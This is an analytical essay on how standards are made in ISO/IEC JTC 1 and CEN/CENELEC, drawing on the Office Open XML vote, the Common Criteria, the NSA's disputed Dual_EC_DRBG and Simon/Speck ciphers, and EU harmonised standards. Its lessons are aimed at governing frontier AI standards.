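The other route was for publicly available specifications (PAS). Once JTC 1 had approved a consortium as a submitter, the consortium could send in its specifications for a vote. A specification could become an international standard in less than a year, compared with up to four years for the full process. Committees can also publish a temporary document called a Publicly Available Specification, but a specification that passed through the PAS route became a full international standard.

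ISO and IEC now have an "adoption process" with two similar routes. A P-member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison can propose an existing document from any source, with the consent of the organisation that published it. A consortium can also apply to become a Recognized Submitter. This status requires a two-thirds vote of the P-members and initially lasts two years. On either route, the P-members have four weeks to vote on whether to begin. If two-thirds agree, the document normally goes to the 12-week enquiry vote, with the usual thresholds.

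An association of AI developers could use this process to turn its own testing rules into an international standard within about a year, but the countries voting on the rules would have had no formal part in writing them. The best-known dispute over the old fast track was about this problem.

### Office Open XML

Office Open XML is a file format for word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft developed it and took it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard after other companies had taken part in the work. Ecma then submitted it to JTC 1's fast track in December 2006. ISO had published a standard for a rival format, OpenDocument, earlier that year.

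ISO's approval of the format was likely to help Microsoft win government contracts, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008). Supporters could also point to one of the format's stated aims, which was to preserve documents created over the previous two decades.

The first vote closed on 2 September 2007 and was open to national bodies from 104 countries, of which 41 were P-members. The draft failed both tests, with 53% of P-members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes against, according to ISO's announcement, reproduced in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007).

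Microsoft described the same result very differently. Its *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) reported that 51 ISO members, or 74% of all qualified votes, had supported the format. This was consistent with ISO's figures because it covered every country that voted. Microsoft's numbers imply that about 69 countries voted for or against, with about 18 opposed, so the format would have passed the second test if one opposing country had changed its vote. The first test was the main obstacle because the format had much less support among the P-members.

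Both sides campaigned for votes. Opponents collected more than 45,000 signatures on an online petition, according to EDRi's *OOXML*, and lobbied national bodies to vote no. But the petition had no formal weight, since each country decides its vote through its own procedures. In the United States, the executive board of INCITS, a national committee on information technology, cast the vote. NIST, the government's standards agency, had a seat on that board and thought the government should stay neutral unless a serious technical problem could not be resolved.

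Opponents also complained that countries were joining committees to influence the outcome. After the first vote, NZOSS, a New Zealand group that opposed the format, wrote in *Vote closes on draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 standard* of a "recent surge" of participating members in SC 34, the subcommittee that would run the resolution meeting. NZOSS urged New Zealand's national body to join the subcommittee too, so that it could raise its own objections.

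JTC 1 had 41 P-members during the vote and 36 in 2010. The drop is consistent with the complaint but does not prove it, because some countries may have joined for this one decision and left afterwards, or they may have left for unrelated reasons. Joining broke no rule if they did so openly. A national body can still become a P-member at any time and vote without a waiting period, although one that loses its status for failing to vote must wait 12 months to regain it.

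National bodies had sent in 3,500 comments with their votes. The organisers removed duplicates, which left just over 1,000 issues for a meeting in Geneva on 25–29 February 2008. According to ISO (2008), delegates discussed the subjects that national bodies considered most important, including accessibility and date formats, and settled the rest by vote. Five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two and a half minutes for each issue. The meeting was therefore a poor substitute for the committee stage that the fast track had skipped, where members could have worked through successive drafts.

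Countries then had until 29 March to change their votes. Enough did for the draft to pass, with 75% of P-members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against.

The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Mackie (2008), in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*, reported questions about whether members had seen the final revisions before voting, or had enough time to do so. In their advice to the technical boards on the appeals, the chief executives of ISO and the IEC concluded that the process had followed JTC 1's rules and that the national bodies' votes had decided the outcome (reposted in part by pbokelly, 2008).

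The boards had to choose between dropping each appeal and setting up a conciliation panel, according to the ballot paper that Groklaw (2008) published. ISO said in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008) that none of the four appeals received the support it needed from two-thirds of the boards' members to go further. On 15 August 2008 ISO and the IEC cleared the standard for publication, about 20 months after Ecma submitted it. This was still quicker than JTC 1's 2001 average of 34 months.

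Six ISO members, including South Africa, responded by questioning whether ISO was still relevant, the Mail & Guardian reported in September. The chief executives' defence was reasonable in that the second vote comfortably passed both tests. But the appellants had questioned whether countries had been able to make an informed decision, and the vote count could not show that.

The 2026 rules would probably have produced a different result. The adoption process now ends if a document submitted for adoption fails its enquiry vote, or if it passes but needs immediate technical changes. The document can then proceed only through regular drafting, and only if the submitter allowed for this at the start. Office Open XML's adoption process would have ended in September 2007, and Microsoft and Ecma could not have rescued it with a five-day meeting and another 30 days for votes. They would have had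 to let national experts revise the text over a longer period or give up on an ISO/IEC standard.

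## Security standards led by the United States: the Common Criteria and two disputed encryption standards

A company and an industry association brought Office Open XML to JTC 1, but in computer security, governments also supply texts. The US government helped create the Common Criteria, a method for evaluating the security of hardware and software that became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. In 2018, however, national representatives dropped two encryption methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed.

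SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee on information security, was responsible for both texts. JTC 1 founded it in 1990, and the German national body runs its secretariat. One of its working groups handles cryptography and another security evaluation. The NSA protects the US government's classified systems and also breaks other countries' codes. It therefore knows a great deal about security, but other countries have reason to be wary of its advice.

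### From national criteria to a shared certificate

The Common Criteria grew out of several earlier sets of rules, including a US Defense Department manual known as the Orange Book, Europe's Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) and a Canadian set. While countries used separate rules, a company that wanted to sell a security product in several countries could face an evaluation in each.

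In 1997 the NSA and NIST formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to oversee evaluations in the United States. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the system. One of NIAP's goals was to help US companies win acceptance for their products abroad. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom signed an arrangement to recognise one another's certificates, so that a product evaluated in one country needed no further evaluation in the others.

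By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members, but only nine issued certificates. The other 13, including India, Israel and Singapore, had no evaluation scheme of their own and agreed to accept certificates from the nine. This let them join without paying for laboratories and a certification office. Cyprus joined on the same terms as recently as August 2025, according to the arrangement's *News and Events* page.

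In the United States, a purchasing rule gave the standard force. From July 2002, federal agencies had to choose evaluated products when they bought commercial security products for national security systems, which hold classified information or support intelligence and military work. NIAP's list grew from about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. The market for security products was also growing, so the rule may not explain all of the increase.

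### How an evaluation works

A company that wants a certificate for a firewall, for example, first writes a security target, which describes the firewall's security functions, its operating environment and the level of assurance the company wants. The company can also claim that the firewall meets a protection profile, a set of security requirements for a whole type of product. Government agencies can write these profiles to tell vendors what they need. In 2006, the US programme required a security target but not a protection profile, so a company could largely choose which claims the laboratory would test.

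The assurance level indicates how much analysis and testing the product receives. It says little about how much the product protects, because a product with few security functions can still undergo a very thorough evaluation. GAO summarised the seven levels:

| Level | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent testing against a specification, for products that face no serious threats |
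| 2 | Low to moderate assurance from an independent evaluation |
| 3 | Independent checks on some of the vendor's test results, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities |
| 4 | An independent search for obvious vulnerabilities |
| 5 | A search that must show resistance to attackers of moderate ability |
| 6 | A search that must show resistance to attackers of high ability |
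| 7 | Complete independent confirmation of the vendor's test results, for extremely high-risk uses |

The company then hires an accredited commercial laboratory and negotiates the price. The United States had ten such laboratories in 2006. The laboratory studies the company's documents, tests the firewall against the security target and writes an unpublished evaluation report. Validators from NIAP review the work as it proceeds. If they are satisfied, NIAP publishes its own validation report, issues the certificate and adds the firewall to a public list from which agencies can choose.

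Because the company selects and pays the laboratory, the laboratory has a reason to be lenient. The validators' review guards against this, and so does a NIST accreditation programme that checks each laboratory every year. By 2006 the NSA managed all the validation work, and NIST had stopped taking part.

Under the original arrangement, members recognised one another's certificates up to level 4. The levels above that were for products that needed the most protection. In the United States, the NSA itself had to test the more demanding parts of these products, and other members, even close allies, had no duty to accept the result.

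### Cost, delay and missing evidence

A typical evaluation could take two years and cost $250,000, according to studies cited in Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, puts a level 2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and a level 4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years.

These estimates differ partly because vendors and laboratories measure different periods. Vendors count from when they decide to seek an evaluation to when they receive the certificate, while laboratories count from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin.

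Buyers noticed the delay. GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies, 18 of which had bought evaluated products. Ten of the 18 said the listed products were not the latest versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed. NIAP also had trouble keeping staff. It lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005 and needed 12 to 24 months to train a replacement, while five to seven new products entered evaluation each month. Qualified people would be even harder to find for a similar frontier AI scheme, and many models would have successors before a two-year evaluation ended.

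The benefits of spending this money and time are much less clear. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, a sceptical blog post about an article on the programme, put the chance of finding a flaw at only 30%. Nobody could settle the matter because NIAP had not collected the laboratories' findings. Its officials said nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors prevented this.

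If the laboratory found a flaw in a particular security function, the vendor could also remove that function from the evaluation and still receive a certificate for the rest. Customers would have to read the security target closely to notice the omission.

Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed products, and 15 of the 18 agencies reported some benefit. Both groups had already invested in the process, so their opinions are weak evidence that the products became more secure. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation had some benefit and was no worse than other kinds of inspection, but was not cost-effective.

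GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures on flaws and fixes, which would not have revealed any one company's secrets. The Defense Department agreed and said NIAP had begun to collect such data. A scheme for testing AI models could require its laboratories by contract to supply this data from the start. Otherwise it might run for years, as NIAP did, without being able to show whether it worked.

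### Why governments narrowed recognition in 2014

On 8 September 2014 the members ratified a new arrangement, replacing one from May 2000. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that members now recognise product certificates up to level 2, including an optional check on how the vendor fixes flaws, and certificates that rely on a "collaborative" protection profile. Vendors, laboratories, member governments and academics write these profiles together, according to CCRA's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*.

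In the CCRA's *Vision Statement*, the members had said they wanted to raise the general security of ordinary commercial products without severely affecting prices or delaying sales. They also wanted evaluations to give comparable and reproducible results, which they thought required more standardisation.

Under the old arrangement, two firewalls could both have level 4 certificates even though their makers had written quite different security targets, so a buyer could not tell from the level which was safer. With a shared profile, every maker has to meet the same requirements. The members therefore gave up automatic recognition of some deeper evaluations, hoping to get results that buyers could compare.

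AI developers' safety frameworks have the same weakness as the old security targets. The Common Criteria members took about 16 years after their first arrangement to make shared profiles central to recognition. A forum for frontier AI could save time by starting with a common profile for each type of danger, although its members would first have to agree on what each profile should contain.

### What happens after certification

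The US Committee on National Security Systems, which set the purchasing rule, warned that a product's place on the list meant only that it had met the claims in its security target, not that it was secure. Agencies still had to decide whether those claims suited their needs, and then install and run the product properly.

A certificate also applies to one version of a product. When a US vendor released a new version, it could ask for a complete new evaluation or join a maintenance programme, in which NIAP looked only at the changes. Either way, the certificate gave customers no information about vulnerabilities discovered after the evaluation. Critics have objected that no permanently staffed body monitors compliance after certification, according to the encyclopedia entry *IEC 15408*.

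The European Union has tried to deal with this in its own scheme based on the Common Criteria, the EUCC. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a product is monitored while its certificate is valid and is subject to procedures for managing and disclosing vulnerabilities. In December 2025 the EU amended its rules for keeping a certificate valid as a product changes and for certifying a whole series of products.

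Developers change frontier AI models after release, and users may get around their safeguards in ways no evaluator thought to try. A standard would at least have to specify which changes require new tests and who can suspend a certificate when someone finds a serious problem.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA's work on encryption standards caused far more suspicion than its role in product evaluation. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers can often work out the secret keys. The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, and ISO standardised it in November 2005, before NIST did, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*.

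The method used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve common in cryptography. Whoever chose the points could have made one a multiple of the other and kept the multiplier secret. With the multiplier and a short stretch of the generator's output, they could work out its internal state and predict its later output. Nobody else could tell from the published points whether they had done this.

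Suspicion grew after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about Bullrun, an NSA programme to defeat encryption. Ashur and Luykx call the generator "backdoored", meaning its designer had built in a hidden way to break it. NIST later withdrew the generator.

The episode is a warning about international approval as well as about the NSA. National bodies had reviewed the method and voted to accept it as a standard, but their votes could not reveal a secret that only the designer might know.

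### Simon and Speck

Simon and Speck are block ciphers, which encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size. An NSA team began designing them in 2011 for devices with little computing power, and the agency published them in 2013. The US national body proposed them to SC 27 in autumn 2014, when the Snowden documents were still recent. The NSA said adopting them would help the Defense Department buy secure equipment on the commercial market. Simon and Speck would have joined PRESENT and CLEFIA, two ciphers already in the ISO/IEC standard for devices with little computing power.

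A block cipher repeats a simple operation for a set number of rounds. Researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The cipher's security margin is the number of rounds beyond the reach of the best attack. More rounds give a larger margin but make the cipher slower. Designers normally publish a rationale that explains these choices and describes the attacks they tried. The NSA published the ciphers without a rationale. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* describes this as a breach of what cryptographers regard as mandatory practice.

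Four national bodies responded to the first consultation on the proposal, with the United States and Russia in favour and Germany and Norway against. SC 27 nevertheless continued, and two of the NSA's designers became the project's editors, which made them responsible for answering other experts' criticisms of their own ciphers. Ashur and Luykx took part in the discussions as experts and strongly criticised the NSA's conduct. Their account of the agency's motives therefore calls for some caution, although the ballot results are less open to interpretation.

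At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, about half the experts who had commented said they did not yet fully understand the ciphers' security, and most wanted a design rationale. One designer replied that providing one was not his job, and that he expected no new results from outside researchers. Participants also recalled a discussion of Dual_EC_DRBG. An NSA representative who had worked on its standardisation called it the "elephant in the room", but said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on.

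The editors later removed the versions with 48-bit blocks and declared that the experts had reached consensus. The draft then went to national bodies, which voted on it three times. By the committee's measure, it needed two-thirds of the votes in favour:

| Meeting after the ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Berlin, October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
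| Wuhan, April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

In the first ballot, another 26 countries abstained. Many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher, so relatively few countries decided the outcome.

The NSA made two concessions after that ballot. It dropped every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits, because several countries considered small blocks insecure. This weakened the case for the ciphers, whose efficiency the NSA had demonstrated mostly with the smaller versions. The NSA also agreed to provide a design rationale, which it published in June 2017.

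The rationale did not satisfy the objectors. It relied heavily on outside researchers' work and did not explain in detail how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds. The designers said the ciphers' security margins averaged about 30% and were over 25% in every case. Experts on the committee recalculated the margins from other figures in the same document and found 12.5% to 27.8% for all but one version of Simon, and no more than 18.2% for any version of Speck.

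The designers replied that the experts had misread a cautious upper limit as an exact figure. They lowered this limit, which applied to one type of attack on Simon, from 50% to 25% and apologised for the lack of clarity. The change improved Simon's margins but did not explain the results for Speck, and outsiders still could not see how the NSA had reached either number.

In Berlin, objectors asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. The NSA did state in writing that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, but this was narrower than what the objectors had asked. Even if an attack on a version with fewer rounds did not break the full cipher, experts would need to know about it to estimate the security margin. The committee also had no way to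 check the NSA's statement.

The second ballot had passed the two-thirds threshold, which the secretariat could have treated as consensus. But the objectors still had substantial concerns, so the committee circulated the draft a third time, and support fell below the threshold. In Wuhan, the editors took part by Skype and asked for a fourth ballot. Eight of the 16 countries represented voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. SC 27 later ratified the cancellation.

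The working group explained that the designers had refused requests for more information and that the dispute was harming ISO's reputation and other projects. It added that its decision was not a judgement on the security or quality of the ciphers. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, said, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you," in a quotation reproduced by East Carolina University. The same page includes a reply from Neal Ziring of the NSA, who said that the agency had analysed the ciphers for several years, that academics had also studied them and that they offered solid security.

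Despite the rejection, ISO published two standards in November 2018 for using the ciphers in radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. SC 27's decisions cover only its own standards. Supporters of an AI test that failed in one committee could similarly look for another committee to adopt it for a particular industry.

### What other countries had to take on trust

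Governments could read the Common Criteria's method and set up their own laboratories and certification offices, so they did not have to trust the NSA's private judgement. They also stood to gain, because their companies could sell certified products in every member country. They still had to trust one another's evaluators, but they limited that risk by recognising only the lower assurance levels.

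Trusting a cipher is different because its users need to know that nobody has found a hidden weakness, and reading the specification cannot prove this. A good design rationale helps because other experts can check which attacks the designers considered and repeat their calculations. The NSA may have had legitimate reasons to withhold its methods, since they could reveal how it attacks other ciphers. But the objectors could not tell whether it was protecting those methods or hiding a weakness.

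Besides secrecy, the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, concerns about small blocks and the editors' manner also contributed to the ciphers' defeat. Even so, most countries that took a position supported the ciphers in every ballot. In the first and third ballots, the ciphers would have passed if one country had switched from no to yes, so even a few countries that might have accepted a fuller explanation from the NSA could have changed the result.

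A US agency that proposed danger thresholds for frontier AI could face the same difficulty, because some evidence about how a model might help with cyberattacks or weapons would probably be classified. CAISI or a similar body might publish its test method and let laboratories in other countries repeat the tests. Those countries could then judge many of the results for themselves, but they would have much less reason to accept a threshold justified only by evidence they could not see.

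## CEN and CENELEC: how voluntary standards gained legal effect in Europe

The European Union routinely gives legal effect to voluntary standards. It writes broad safety requirements into law, asks European standards bodies for the technical detail, and presumes that a product meets those requirements if it follows the resulting standard.

Three bodies develop European standards. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) covers most industries, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) covers electrical technology, and ETSI covers telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national bodies that also represent European countries in ISO and the IEC.

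### Standards for a common market

National standards bodies founded CEN in 1961, while the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, was removing tariffs among its six members. Differing national standards could keep out foreign products as effectively as tariffs. Electrical engineers organised separately, as they had internationally. They merged two overlapping European groups into CENELEC in 1973, the year Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community.

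National safety laws were a bigger obstacle to trade than national standards, because companies had to obey the laws. The Community tried to replace these laws with common ones, product by product, and put the technical detail in the legislation itself. One 1974 directive dealt only with rear-view mirrors on tractors. Ministers had to agree unanimously, so a single government could delay a directive for years. They also had to amend the law when the technology changed.

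The Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, removed part of the problem in 1979. West Germany had blocked cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The court ruled that member countries should normally admit products lawfully sold in another. But countries could still exclude a product for good reasons, such as protecting health, so manufacturers continued to face different safety rules.

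A 1973 law on electrical equipment had already tried another method. It set general safety objectives and left the detail to standards. On 7 May 1985, ministers adopted a resolution that extended this idea to other products, under the name "New Approach". It had four main principles:

- Legislators set only the essential requirements, such as protection against choking or electric shock.
- Standards bodies write the technical specifications.
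- The standards remain voluntary.
- Authorities must presume that a product made to those standards meets the essential requirements. A manufacturer that chooses another method has to prove that its product meets them.

Laws on toys and machinery followed in 1988 and 1989. The New Approach doesn't fully explain the faster pace, because a treaty change that took effect in 1987 also let ministers pass most single-market laws without unanimity.

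Regulation 1025/2012 sets the current rules for the system. It deals mainly with harmonised standards, which the European bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. About 3,650 of the 27,000 European standards in force are harmonised, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026).

### How a toy standard acquires legal force

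EU law requires toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, to be too big to swallow or inhale. The law doesn't specify a minimum size, but the European toy standard, EN 71, sets one with a test cylinder about 32 mm across. A toy fails if it, or any part that comes off it, fits entirely inside the cylinder.

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. Each year the Commission publishes a work programme, such as *Programa de trabajo de la Unión de 2026 sobre normalización europea* (2026), listing the standards it intends to request. It then drafts a formal request with a deadline, consults the standards bodies and puts the request to a committee of member countries. CEN has a month to reply and may refuse.

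If CEN accepts, a technical committee of national delegations drafts the standard. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to satisfy. The annex matters because a toy maker gets legal protection only for the requirements that the standard covers.

CEN then sends the draft to its national members for a public enquiry, which normally lasts 12 weeks. Each member collects comments in its own country, so a small toy company or a consumer group can respond in its own language. The committee revises the text, and the members usually hold a final vote. ISO counts every country's vote equally, but CEN also weights votes by the size of the country. To pass, a draft needs a majority of the members that vote and a larger majority of the weighted vote.

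Every member, including those that voted against the standard, must then publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Under Regulation 1025/2012, national bodies in the EU may not publish a conflicting text while a harmonised standard is in preparation. ISO has no comparable rule, and its members may vote for a standard and then ignore it. Unless its members accepted a similar duty, a forum for frontier AI could easily produce standards that coexist with five or six national versions.

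At this point EN 71 would still have no special legal status. Consultants under contract to the Commission assess whether the text satisfies the request and the law, and the Commission decides. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette, and it can exclude a clause it considers inadequate. A member country or the European Parliament can formally object before or after the citation.

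Citation creates the presumption of conformity. A toy maker that has applied cited standards covering all the relevant requirements may check its own product, declare that it complies and attach the CE mark. If it uses a different method, or if no suitable standard exists, it must send a sample to a notified body to examine. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* points out that the standards matter most to small companies, which can rarely afford to develop their own methods. Despite the presumption, an inspector who finds that a toy is dangerous can still have it removed from sale.

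The Commission estimates that the whole process takes six years on average. Companies may therefore have to obey a new law before the standard meant to help them is ready. This has already been a problem for JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC.

### When an ISO or IEC standard becomes a European one

CEN and ISO signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 so that European experts would not waste effort writing standards on the same subject in both organisations. For each shared project, they decide which organisation will lead, and the other organisation's members can follow the work and comment.

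The finished draft goes to the members of ISO and CEN at the same time. If both approve it, it becomes an ISO standard and a European one, with "EN ISO" in its title. If only ISO's members approve it, ISO can publish it alone. European countries vote in both, but only the CEN result binds them.

CENELEC and the IEC work together even more closely, now under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016. CENELEC normally offers new projects to the IEC first, and IEC drafts go to a parallel European vote. CENELEC can add "common modifications" where European conditions or laws differ. Most CENELEC standards are identical to IEC standards or based on them.

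These agreements give European countries a reason to invest in ISO and IEC work, and let companies outside Europe influence the standards used in European law. An American manufacturer can help write an ISO standard that later gives its products a presumption of conformity in the EU. But the Commission still has to assess the text against the EU's requirements. An ISO text written for worldwide use may omit some of those requirements, in which case CEN has to add to it.

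Industry generally wants European harmonised standards to stay close to international ones. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, asked for better data on where harmonised standards originate and how they match international ones. Without such data, it is hard to tell how often Europe departs from an international text for good reason.

### The courts treat standards as law

For three decades, the EU benefited from standards that had legal effects while treating their texts as private documents. Two court cases made this position hard to maintain.

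The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings later cracked, and Elliott sued Irish Asphalt, blaming pyrite in the stone, a mineral that can swell. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard that was the national version of a harmonised one, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard.

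The EU Court of Justice ruled in October 2016 that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard cited in the *Official Journal* is part of EU law. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and given it legal effects by citing it. But the court also held that EU law did not oblige the Irish courts to use the standard's methods to decide whether Irish Asphalt had broken its contract.

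The ruling gave the Commission a strong reason to check standards thoroughly, since a mistake in a cited standard would be a mistake in EU law. It also raised the question of whether standards should be free to read, because CEN's national members sell them and few other parts of EU law are available only to people who pay.

In 2018, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal documents online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of which concerned toys. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed.

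In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards, and it did not order the Commission to put every standard online, since the case concerned a request for four documents. But the reasoning applies to any harmonised standard, including those that began as ISO or IEC texts, which those organisations also sell.

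Free access to standards threatens how standards bodies fund their work. According to Area C's *Europa, necessario sistema di normazione solido e non frammentato*, CEN and CENELEC support wider access if they can keep copyright protection and a sustainable source of funding. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, describes the copyright issue as unresolved. A body that wrote binding standards for frontier AI would be wise to find a source of income from the start that doesn't depend on charging for access.

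### Who may vote on a requested standard

If harmonised standards are part of EU law, it matters who approves them. This was a particular concern at ETSI, where companies can be members themselves. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations in 64 countries, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes* (2026). A foreign company could therefore vote on a standard that would help determine what was lawful in Europe.

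The Commission proposed an amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 in February 2022, and Parliament and the member countries reached a deal that October. Newsbomb's *Αλλάζουν όλα στην ευρωπαϊκή διαδικασία τυποποίησης* describes the main change. When the Commission requests a standard, the national standards bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) must take the key decisions, including whether to accept the request and whether to adopt the finished standard.

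Experts from other countries can still help with the drafting. BSI, for example, has remained a member of CEN since Britain left the EU, but its vote no longer counts in decisions on harmonised standards. American AI companies can also send engineers to the committees through their European offices and lobby national bodies, but they can't vote.

The amendment made the system more accountable to Europe but no more accountable to elected politicians, because many of the national bodies that now take the decisions are private associations.

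### The argument over delegation

There is a good practical case for leaving technical detail to CEN and CENELEC. Toy makers and test laboratories know far more than legislators about how toys break, and they pay for the time their staff spend on standards. Parliament can leave the law unchanged for years while a standards committee improves the tests. The standards are also voluntary, so an inventor with a better method can use it.

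Critics reply that technical details often involve political choices. A larger cylinder in the toy test would prevent more choking, but it would also keep more toys off the market. The committee members who decide on that trade-off are mostly people whose employers can afford to send them. Deciding how much risk from an AI model is acceptable would be a much more serious choice of the same kind.

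The voluntary status of the standards is also less of a safeguard than it appears. A company that uses another method may have to pay for an outside examination and persuade an assessor that its evidence is good enough, so most companies have little reason to try. A committee that writes the easiest route to compliance therefore has a lot of influence over what companies do.

Since the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, EU law has limited how far public institutions may hand discretionary powers to outside bodies. Defenders of the system argue that the Commission has not handed over its powers, because no standard gains legal effect without the Commission's agreement. This argument is legally convincing, but it depends on officials being able to judge a text they lacked the expertise to write.

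ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights. It also wants a permanent team of specialists inside the Commission to replace the outside consultants. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, recommends checking each standardisation request before the standards bodies receive it. The committee also insists that standards must not regulate working conditions or collective bargaining.

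Manufacturers, by contrast, complain about the citation process. *Less paper, more standards* (2025), from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, argues that Europe has enough standards but that persistent failures in citing them leave companies waiting for officials to recognise work they have already done.

Both complaints could be right. Careful public checks make a privately written standard more legitimate, but they take time and expertise, and the Commission has relied on contractors for much of that expertise. A government that wanted to give legal effect to private standards for frontier AI would need its own specialists to review them. An AI safety institute might be able to do this, provided it had not also written the standard.

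### The 2026 proposal to replace the regulation

The Commission started to revise the whole system in 2025. According to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), it completed an evaluation in July 2025 and consulted the public that autumn. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* explains that the Commission regards delays in standard-setting as one of the "Terrible Ten", its term for the ten worst barriers in the single market.

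On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal Regulation 1025/2012. It expects the changes to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the Commission also expects companies to save €300 million a year in compliance costs. These forecasts depend on committees meeting deadlines they have often missed.

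EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) sets out the main measures. Requested standards would have clearer deadlines, and companies could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity until the full standard was finished. The Commission could make more use of specifications from outside the European system. It would also publish harmonised standards in free online repositories, in line with the court's reasoning.

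Two of the measures would weaken the special position of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. When a need was urgent or highly specialised, the Commission could consult them and then send a request to another designated body. It could also fall back on "common specifications", technical requirements that it adopts itself. Companies that follow these get a presumption of conformity without a standard. Some EU laws already allow common specifications, and the proposal would clarify when the Commission may use them.

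CEN and CENELEC agree that the system should be faster, but warn that parallel routes could fragment it. In a separate dispute over cybersecurity rules, they accepted specifications from ENISA only as a last resort. CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards* reports that they suggested the EU's new toy safety law as a model for limiting the use of such specifications. The standards bodies have an interest in keeping their position. Even so, a company that had followed a Commission specification might face costs if a different standard later replaced it.

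For frontier AI, the fallback could be useful because a committee has less reason to delay if it knows the Commission can act without it. But the Commission might write the specification with fewer experts and less outside scrutiny.

The proposal also has a geopolitical purpose. ABC Color reports that European standards would still normally match international ones, but the new law would explicitly allow them to differ. For sensitive products, the EU could decide case by case to admit only participants from the EU and like-minded countries. The Commission's reasons for the revision include growing competition over global standards while the EU still has none of its own for key technologies such as AI. An EU source told ABC Color that China was investing heavily in standards.

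ETSI had objected in April to a stricter rule in the cybersecurity proposal, which would exclude suppliers that the EU considered high-risk. It warned that a company shut out of European committees could still help write the international versions of their standards in ISO and the IEC. Help Net Security notes a precedent from 2019, when US trade restrictions on certain companies affected their participation in telecommunications standards. The US government eventually softened the rules. A US-led AI forum that excluded Chinese developers could face the problem ETSI described, since those developers would still have seats in the ISO/IEC committees.

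Small companies are unhappy for different reasons. The proposal would require national bodies to make it cheaper for them to take part, but SMEunited, a federation of small-business associations, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal might confine their role to supporting EU legislation. OpenForum Europe was more positive in its *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), and expects open source communities to benefit significantly.

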